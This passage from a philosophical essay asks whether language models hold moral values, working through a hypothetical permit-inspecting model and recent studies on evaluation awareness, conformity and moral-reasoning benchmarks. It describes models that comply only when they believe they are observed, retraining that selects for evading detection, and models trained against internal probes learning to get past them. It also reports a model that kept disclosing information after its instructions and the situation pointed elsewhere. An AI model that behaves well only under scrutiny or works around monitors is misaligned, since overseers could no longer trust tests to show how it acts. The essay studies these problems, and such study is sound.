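*Agentic Pressure* (2026) uses a rival motive that a model is more likely to have: finishing the user's task. The experiments put the user's goal in conflict with a norm, so that the right response is to refuse and explain why. The hypothesis is that agents under this pressure will mistake refusal for failure. If training has strengthened a model's tendency to complete tasks, refusing goes against that tendency, which is at least something like a sacrifice.

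The inequality from the bribery example then roughly applies. Let c be the strength of the model's tendency to finish the task, and B the strength of its tendency to give answers that people approve of. If B is greater than c, the model will refuse whether or not the tenants' safety matters to it. Researchers could raise c gradually, such as by making the user's request more urgent, and record when the model stops refusing. If it kept refusing at much higher values of c for an occupied building than for an empty one, its refusals would depend on the danger. But a model that predicts approval could show the same difference, unless the test used a danger that people tend to overlook.

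### Whether longer reasoning is effort

Many models can write pages of reasoning before they answer, but this is not effort like the inspector's when she gives up her evening to read accident reports at home. A model has no free time to lose, and somebody else pays for the computing. Its reasoning may be long because the case is difficult, just as people in Krajbich and colleagues' experiments slowed down when they liked two options about equally, or it may be long because training rewarded long answers.

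Longer reasoning would be closer to a sacrifice if it used up something the model needed for its task. Suppose the permit model can write only a fixed amount, barely enough to finish its report, and it uses a third of this to work out whether children could fall over a railing nobody asked about. It has then put the children's safety ahead of the report. The same reasoning would be much weaker evidence of a held value if the model's instructions had told it to look for hazards.

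### Ease without temptation

Aristotle's virtuous person has appetites that agree with her reason. A model that refuses every bribe without hesitation might look like her, but if it has no appetites, it refuses easily because, like a calculator, it is never tempted. Sison and Redín (2021), in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, go further and distinguish what machines do from voluntary action altogether. If they are right, a machine can be neither virtuous nor continent.

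A functionalist can treat the model like Foot's rich man, whose honesty is in doubt until we know what he would do if he were poor. Researchers would first have to give the model a goal that a bad permit would serve, and could then repeat the same request many times. A model that refused in 600 of 1,000 identical runs would have something like competing tendencies, unlike one that refused every time. But a model with a rigid rule might also refuse every time, as might an inspector who had absorbed a rule.

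A model's account of its own struggles is weak evidence that it had any. Human writing is full of people agonising over decisions, so a model could write that it felt torn even if nothing in it was in conflict. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, call the habit of perceiving a mind behind such language "linguistic pareidolia", after the tendency to see faces in clouds.

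Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, argues that an ethical dilemma is always a problem for a particular person, and that the force of what she says about it depends partly on the life she has led. When the inspector says she couldn't live with herself if she approved the staircase, she is talking about years she will have to live through. The permit model may produce the same sentence and never process another word about that building. The sentence would be somewhat better evidence if the model produced it mainly in cases where repeated runs gave mixed answers.

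## What tests on language models show

The city will want to test its permit model before letting it issue real permits. Suppose the model reviews photographs of a thousand staircases and refuses every unsafe one. Baum, Binkytė and Jahn (2026) argue in *Norms at a Price* that no such result can show what the model would do when nobody is checking. Their argument concerns reinforcement learning, the part of training in which developers score a model's conduct and adjust the model towards conduct that scored well.

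### What a score can't tell apart

Imagine two permit models. One always refuses unsafe staircases. The other refuses them when somebody seems likely to check, and otherwise issues whatever permit finishes the job. Baum and colleagues reason as follows:

1. Training responds only to conduct that somebody scores.
2. In every scored case, the two models do the same thing.
3. They therefore get the same score, and the score gives training no reason to prefer either.
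4. They differ only in unscored cases, and anyone who scored one of those would turn it into a scored case.

Which of the two models emerges must then depend on what the model's design and earlier training make easy to learn. A bias towards simple solutions would favour the model that always refuses, because it need not work out whether anyone is checking. But models already adjust to context in many ways, and reusing that ability would favour the model whose refusals depend on being checked. Baum and colleagues do not say which bias is stronger. A thousand refusals are equally likely under either model, so they don't help to tell the two apart.

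This assumes that the second model never mistakes a test for an unchecked case. Suppose the city disguises 20 tests as ordinary applications, and the second model has an 80% chance of recognizing each one. It would pass all 20 only about 1% of the time, so a perfect result would raise the probability that the model being tested always refuses from 50% to 99%. If the chance of recognizing each test were 99%, the second model would pass all 20 about 82% of the time, and a perfect result would raise that probability only to 55%. Baum and colleagues reply that a disguised test is still a scored case, and that a model can learn whatever separates it from real use. This is a strong objection to training on disguised tests. A disguised test kept out of training can still catch a model that mistakes it for real use, though developers would have to guess how often models make that mistake.

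Developers also release a model, look for failures, and retrain it on the ones they find. Baum and colleagues argue that this selects for passing detection. They compare it to the philosopher Elliott Sober's example of a sieve that lets only small balls through. If the small balls happen to be green, green balls collect underneath, although the sieve sorts only by size.

Removing only those who are caught can still do some good. Suppose 50 of 100 inspectors take bribes, and their director catches and dismisses 40 of them. The honest share of those who remain is 83%, up from 50%, though 10 still take bribes. Retraining a model is less reassuring than dismissing an inspector, because the model that failed stays in use. It may learn to stop the misconduct, or only to avoid it in the circumstances in which it was caught.

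According to Baum and colleagues, the argument also applies to written rules, because a model learns how to use them by having its conduct scored. One model might treat a document like Anthropic's constitution as binding and another might treat it as a clue to what will score well, but both would follow it whenever someone was scoring them.

Baum and colleagues go further and claim that a model trained in this way learns a norm only as a penalty, so that a forbidden act "costs something if noticed". The argument about scores doesn't establish that. Kant's shopkeeper, who is honest for profit, charges the same prices as a rival who values honesty, but it doesn't follow that every shopkeeper is honest for profit. Baum and colleagues also allow that training may produce models that always comply. A model learns most of what it takes from human writing before anyone scores its conduct, and this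 could influence which kind of model it becomes. The safer conclusion is only that good scores can't establish that a model holds a value.

### Models that recognise tests

The argument would matter less in practice if models couldn't tell tests from real use. Baum and colleagues cite Joe Needham and colleagues' *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) as evidence that models have this ability, called evaluation awareness. Models read transcripts and judged which came from tests. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model would rank the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline and 50% for guessing. Both models and people recognised tests more easily in transcripts of a model acting as an agent than in transcripts of chats. Other work that Baum and colleagues cite found no single clue that makes every model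 suspect a test, but several clues together raised suspicion in all the models studied.

Some models have behaved differently when they inferred that they were being observed, although many others have not. A model that recognises a test may still behave as it would have otherwise, but its good conduct is weaker evidence that it holds moral values, because a model that complies only under observation would behave the same way in the test.

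Researchers could try to avoid the problem by looking inside the model, for example by training a probe, a simple classifier that reads some property from the model's internal activity. Baum and colleagues point out that somebody has to label which training examples show a model that really complies. If those labels come from observed conduct, the probe has the same problem. And if developers then penalise models that the probe flags, training will favour models that get past it.

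Researchers can test a probe of a model's internals by building models that are known to comply only under observation and checking whether the probe identifies them. But a probe that works on deliberately built examples may fail on a model that developed the same habit by itself. Baum and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet certify a model's values from its internals. Certification is a demanding standard, however, and a probe that identified many differently built examples, and that developers had never trained against, would still provide some evidence of whether a model holds its values or complies only when observed.

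### Whether held values are the right goal

Baum and colleagues think that getting a model to internalise a norm is the wrong goal, even if someone could verify that it had done so. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier argued that people who keep agreements even when cheating would go unnoticed do better than cheats, provided others can tell the two apart more often than chance and exclude cheats from later cooperation. Baum and colleagues say that neither condition holds for a model, because training doesn't reveal its disposition and it loses nothing by being retrained or replaced.

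Gauthier's conditions are about whether honesty would benefit a model. Someone who holds a value doesn't keep to it because of the benefit, so a model might be able to hold a value even though those conditions aren't met.

Baum and colleagues' other reason is that they think machines, unlike people, have no claim to the last word on their own conduct. That claim is part of why we let people with good judgement make exceptions. Baum and colleagues would instead make it impossible for machines to violate the rules. The city could use software that won't issue a permit without an engineer's signature, and then it wouldn't matter why the model complied.

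That is good advice about signatures. But the permit model is mainly used to judge whether joists look sound, and software that requires a signature can't stop it from describing a rotten joist as a good one. Baum and colleagues accept that norms such as those against manipulation need case-by-case interpretation, and that something like a disposition may be unavoidable for such norms. People can trust a disposition without giving up control, as cities do when they hire inspectors they believe to be honest and still audit them.

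### Voting in public and in secret

A test may expose conformity even if it can't show that a model holds a value. Bito and colleagues placed each of six models in an imaginary meeting of 20 people who had to decide whether to display an apple or a banana. The prompt gave the model a private preference for one fruit and said that some of the other people preferred the alternative. The model's vote was visible to everyone in one version and secret in another. They ran each condition 120 times.

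When four people disagreed with them, four of the six models conformed more often if the vote was public. GPT-5.1 barely reacted to publicity alone, but it conformed much more when the prompt added that the vote would count in a performance review. Llama 3.1 8B did not conform more often under any of the changes. The other five models also conformed more often when the prompt said that the other people had seen the room and noted its wall colour and lighting, which is a form of informational influence.

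The public and secret versions differ by one sentence, so mentioning an audience can evidently change what a model chooses. The size of the effect is less certain. Five of the models ran at settings that make a model give nearly the same answer each time, so 120 runs are much less informative than 120 people would be. The models may also have been predicting how a person in that meeting would vote. Giving way to colleagues about fruit is ordinary politeness, and someone with firm moral values could do it too. A closer test would have the permit model vote on a safety question, such as whether to approve a rotten staircase.

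Bito and colleagues also looked for two kinds of conformity inside one model, Llama 3.1 70B. They recorded its internal activity just before it answered, once with the sentence about a public vote and once with the sentence about a secret one, and subtracted the second record from the first. They did the same for the statements that the others had or hadn't seen the room. Each subtraction gives a vector, a list of numbers that can be treated as a direction. They compared the two directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The similarity was below zero in roughly the first 25 layers and rose sharply in the last five, where the model prepares its output.

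They suggest that the model may represent normative and informational conformity differently, and say that their analysis is still under way. A simpler explanation is that the sentences differ in topic. One pair is about ballots and the other is about walls and lighting, so the activity could differ even if the model conformed for the same reason in both cases. Researchers could check this by describing the audience in many different ways and seeing whether the direction stays the same.

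### Conformity with nobody to conform to

Repeated text might sway a model even when it isn't attributed to any speaker. Hu and Qu (2026) tested this on six small open models in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*. Each model answered a factual or reasoning question, saw some inserted text, and answered again. In the main conditions, the text gave the same wrong answer six times, and only the supposed source changed.

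| What the model saw before answering again | Correct answers it gave up |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| An answer option that did not exist | 15.2% |
| Six numbered people giving a wrong answer | 57.4% |
| The same wrong answer with no speaker | 66.5% |
| Named people giving it in a conversational way | 66.8% |
| A panel of expert professors giving it | 79.4% |

Most of the apparent deference to a group therefore remained when there was no group. The models also corrected 63.1% of their initial mistakes when the inserted text was right and had no speaker. Whether the text looked like evidence mattered more than whether it came from a person. In a separate comparison, two models gave up 85 to 99% of their correct answers when the wrong answer was attributed to a person, a database, an expert or a reference work, but 52% when it was described as an unrelated random string.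 Hu and Qu think most of the effect is informational.

These results undermine any study that counts every change towards a majority as social conformity. Bito and colleagues' comparison avoids this problem because the others' opinions were the same in the public and secret votes. However, Hu and Qu tested small models on questions with correct answers, so a larger model might respond differently to a moral question.

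In *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity*, Zhong and colleagues (2025) also found mainly informational influence. They gave nine models one private clue and the decisions of one to three advisers, then estimated how much weight each kind of evidence received. A weight of 1 is correct under the rules of probability. In a legal task where each clue or adviser was right only 55% of the time, the models gave the advisers' decisions a weight above 1.55 and their own clue a weight of 0.81. Zhong and colleagues call this pattern "normative-like", but overrating advisers isn't the same as seeking their approval, and the task offered the models no approval to gain.

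### Acceptable answers and the reasons behind them

Moral tests of language models have often checked whether the models' answers are acceptable. Haas and colleagues (2026) distinguished moral performance, which is producing acceptable answers, from moral competence, which is being able to produce them for morally appropriate reasons. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) explains that Haas and colleagues worry about a "facsimile problem", in which a model might imitate moral reasoning without stable commitments behind it.

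A model can give acceptable answers just by predicting what people approve of, and models are very good at this. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling et al., 2025) tested how well models estimate how appropriate people find various acts in 555 everyday situations. The leading models came closer to the average human judgement than most individual participants did. A permit model's acceptable answers are therefore weak evidence that it holds moral values, as is a refusal in an office where everybody refuses.

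*Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* (Nunes and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to test for more than acceptable answers. It compared models' responses to a questionnaire about general moral principles with their responses to one about particular cases. GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 were fairly consistent within each questionnaire but contradicted themselves between the two. Both models are now several generations old.

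In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) examined the reasons that 13 more recent models gave in response to six well-known dilemmas. They collected over 600 answers and had other language models assign each one to one of Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning. About 86% were at the top two stages, where people appeal to abstract principles. They put the usual human figure at about 20%. They call this "moral ventriloquism", meaning that training has given the models the language of mature moral reasoning without the development that normally produces it.

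Reaching Kohlberg's high stages was never a good sign of held values, since about half of Colby and Damon's moral exemplars scored at the conventional level. Kasat and colleagues acknowledge that their interpretation may be circular. Training rewards models for talking about rights, dignity and principles, and similar talk defines Kohlberg's top stages. A high score therefore isn't evidence either way about whether a model means what it writes.

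The researchers also found that some models gave high-stage reasons for choices that fitted a lower stage. If an inspector spoke about tenants' safety and then passed the staircase because the director wanted it passed, we would doubt that she meant what she said. But Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, and people at different stages can make the same choice. A model that refuses to break a promise might be following a rule or respecting a person. The mismatch therefore depends partly on how the researchers matched choices to stages. Across all the models, reasons and choices were fairly strongly associated.

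### The same dilemma in different words

Libert and colleagues ask whether a model's decisions are coherent enough to express any policy, whatever its moral content, and propose four conditions for this. They don't judge the model's reasons. Someone who rigidly follows a rule, or who accurately tracks what people approve of, could meet most of the conditions.

| Condition | What the model has to do | Rigid rule-follower | Accurate norm-tracker |
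|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict stability | Decide the same way when only the wording changes | Passes | Passes |
| Monotonicity | Not swing back and forth as the stakes rise | Passes | Passes |
| Decisiveness | Not choose as if by tossing a coin | Passes | Passes where the norm is clear |
| Pareto viability | Take the option that everyone involved prefers and the authorities permit | May fail | Passes |

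Libert and colleagues tested nine models in three imaginary jobs. In one, the model monitors a factory where a chemical leak is developing. It can enter a code to intervene, or wait for a legal review as its instructions require. They wrote each scenario in five wordings and at five levels of stakes, and ran each of the 25 combinations 100 times.

At a single level of stakes, changing only the wording shifted the rate at which one model took the measured action by 99 percentage points. For eight of the nine models, wording shifted the rate by more than 50 points in at least one scenario. Libert and colleagues combined the four conditions into a score from 0 to 1, which falls to 0 if a model completely fails any of them. The same model could score very differently in different scenarios. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 on the chemical leak and 0.21 on a scenario about a bank's data policy.

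These results are hard to explain either by a held value or by conformity to a norm. The danger from the leak and what people expect are the same in every wording, so a model that intervenes under one wording and waits under another is responding to something else. We could usually assume that a human inspector's refusal came from a value, a rule, a fear or a belief about what is right, but before we assume this of a model, we have to rule out that its refusal came from the phrasing of the request.

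Libert and colleagues consider two explanations for why the model's choices vary with wording. The model may have a policy that the wording partly obscures, or it may have no policy and only be responding to different texts. Their data fit both. They chose dilemmas in which either option is defensible, and something small can tip an agent that finds two options nearly equal. People's choices also vary with wording, and the study had no human comparison group. We would learn more from rewording a case in which one option is clearly wrong, such as an inspector taking a large bribe to pass a staircase that is about to collapse.

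Coherence alone isn't enough for a value to count as held. In the bank scenario, the model could answer a customer's question about data policy directly or send a link, which it was instructed to prefer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly always answered and Kimi K2.6 usually sent the link, yet both scored about 0.8 for coherence. Claude kept answering even after the legal team had said that the internal documents contained errors and the customer had asked to read the policy online, when its disclosure no longer served the customer. This resembles the inspector who keeps testing the joists in a condemned building, whom we suspected of following an absorbed rule.

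### The case for models' moral reasoning

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, think the sceptics have underestimated models because of how they tested them. They re-examined MoReBench, a collection of dilemmas for which philosophers listed what a good analysis should include. Models had seemed to do poorly because their essays omitted many of the listed items. But the models had been given a different task from the philosophers, who had to write a list rather than an essay.

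When Zhu and Lazar asked models to write lists, as the philosophers had, three leading models covered 84 to 89% of what the philosophers had included, compared with 68 to 72% when the models wrote essays. Eleven models also raised considerations that the philosophers had missed. On the hundred dilemmas where the philosophers seemed most likely to have an advantage, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 instances of a model making a point that the philosopher didn't, and 2,542 of the reverse. They also report that 44% of the philosophers' criteria were too specific by the benchmark's own standard. Rewriting those criteria raised the models' essay scores by an average of 18.4 points.

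This is good evidence that models know which considerations matter, but it is less clear how finely the measure separates good reasoners from poor ones. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, covered 86% of the philosophers' points, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. In addition, a language model judged whether each point matched, and a longer list is more likely to match something.

Zhu and Lazar distinguish knowing the relevant considerations from organising them into a reasonable answer, and their evidence is strongest for the knowledge. Svavarsdóttir's Patrick has that knowledge but doesn't care, and a model that only predicted what people approve of would need it too. So Zhu and Lazar can be right about models' moral reasoning without showing what motivates the models. Their results are also compatible with those of Libert and colleagues, because a model might list every relevant consideration but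 still act on different ones depending on the wording.

### Learning the value or the surface

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model that learns from people's choices picks up the values behind them or only superficial features. It first ties a value to a superficial feature and then separates them. For example, a model might see a user repeatedly choose a formal assistant that avoids harm over an informal one that is fair. It then has to predict whether the same user would choose an informal assistant that avoids harm or a formal one that is fair. The model has generalised from the value if it predicts the first, and from the style if it predicts the second.

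Nine models followed the underlying value only 30% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Showing them 40 examples instead of five made almost no difference. Telling them to go by the underlying value raised the rate to 33%, and asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25%. The models dated from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

The benchmark measures what models infer about a user, not the models' own values. The examples fit both interpretations equally well, so a model that predicts from style hasn't made a logical error. When Ashkinaze and colleagues told people a user's values, they predicted her choices correctly 91% of the time, but we don't know how often they would have worked out those values from the examples.

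Even so, researchers could adapt the design to separate values from conformity by replacing formal style with popularity. They would train a model on decisions that were both safe for tenants and popular with other inspectors, then test it on staircases where the safe decision was unpopular. A model that had learned only to follow other inspectors would approve the unsafe staircases.

The same experiment could show whether training a model on reasons helps. Researchers would train one copy on the decisions alone and another on the decisions with an explanation of how each protected tenants, and compare the two on the unpopular cases. Earlier results give some reason to expect a difference. Kasat and colleagues cite An and Du's *MoralReason* (2025), which found that rewarding structured moral reasoning can improve a model's decisions in cases unlike those it trained on. Kelman's experiment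 with the science education programme had a similar result in people.

Baum and colleagues' argument still applies, because developers score written reasons as they do other conduct. A model could learn to write about tenants whenever its answer is likely to be scored. The comparison would be more convincing if the final test included some condemned buildings and the researchers scored no explanations in it. If the copy trained on reasons values tenants' safety, it should refuse permits for unsafe staircases that other inspectors pass, and stop insisting on repairs where nobody will use the stairs again.
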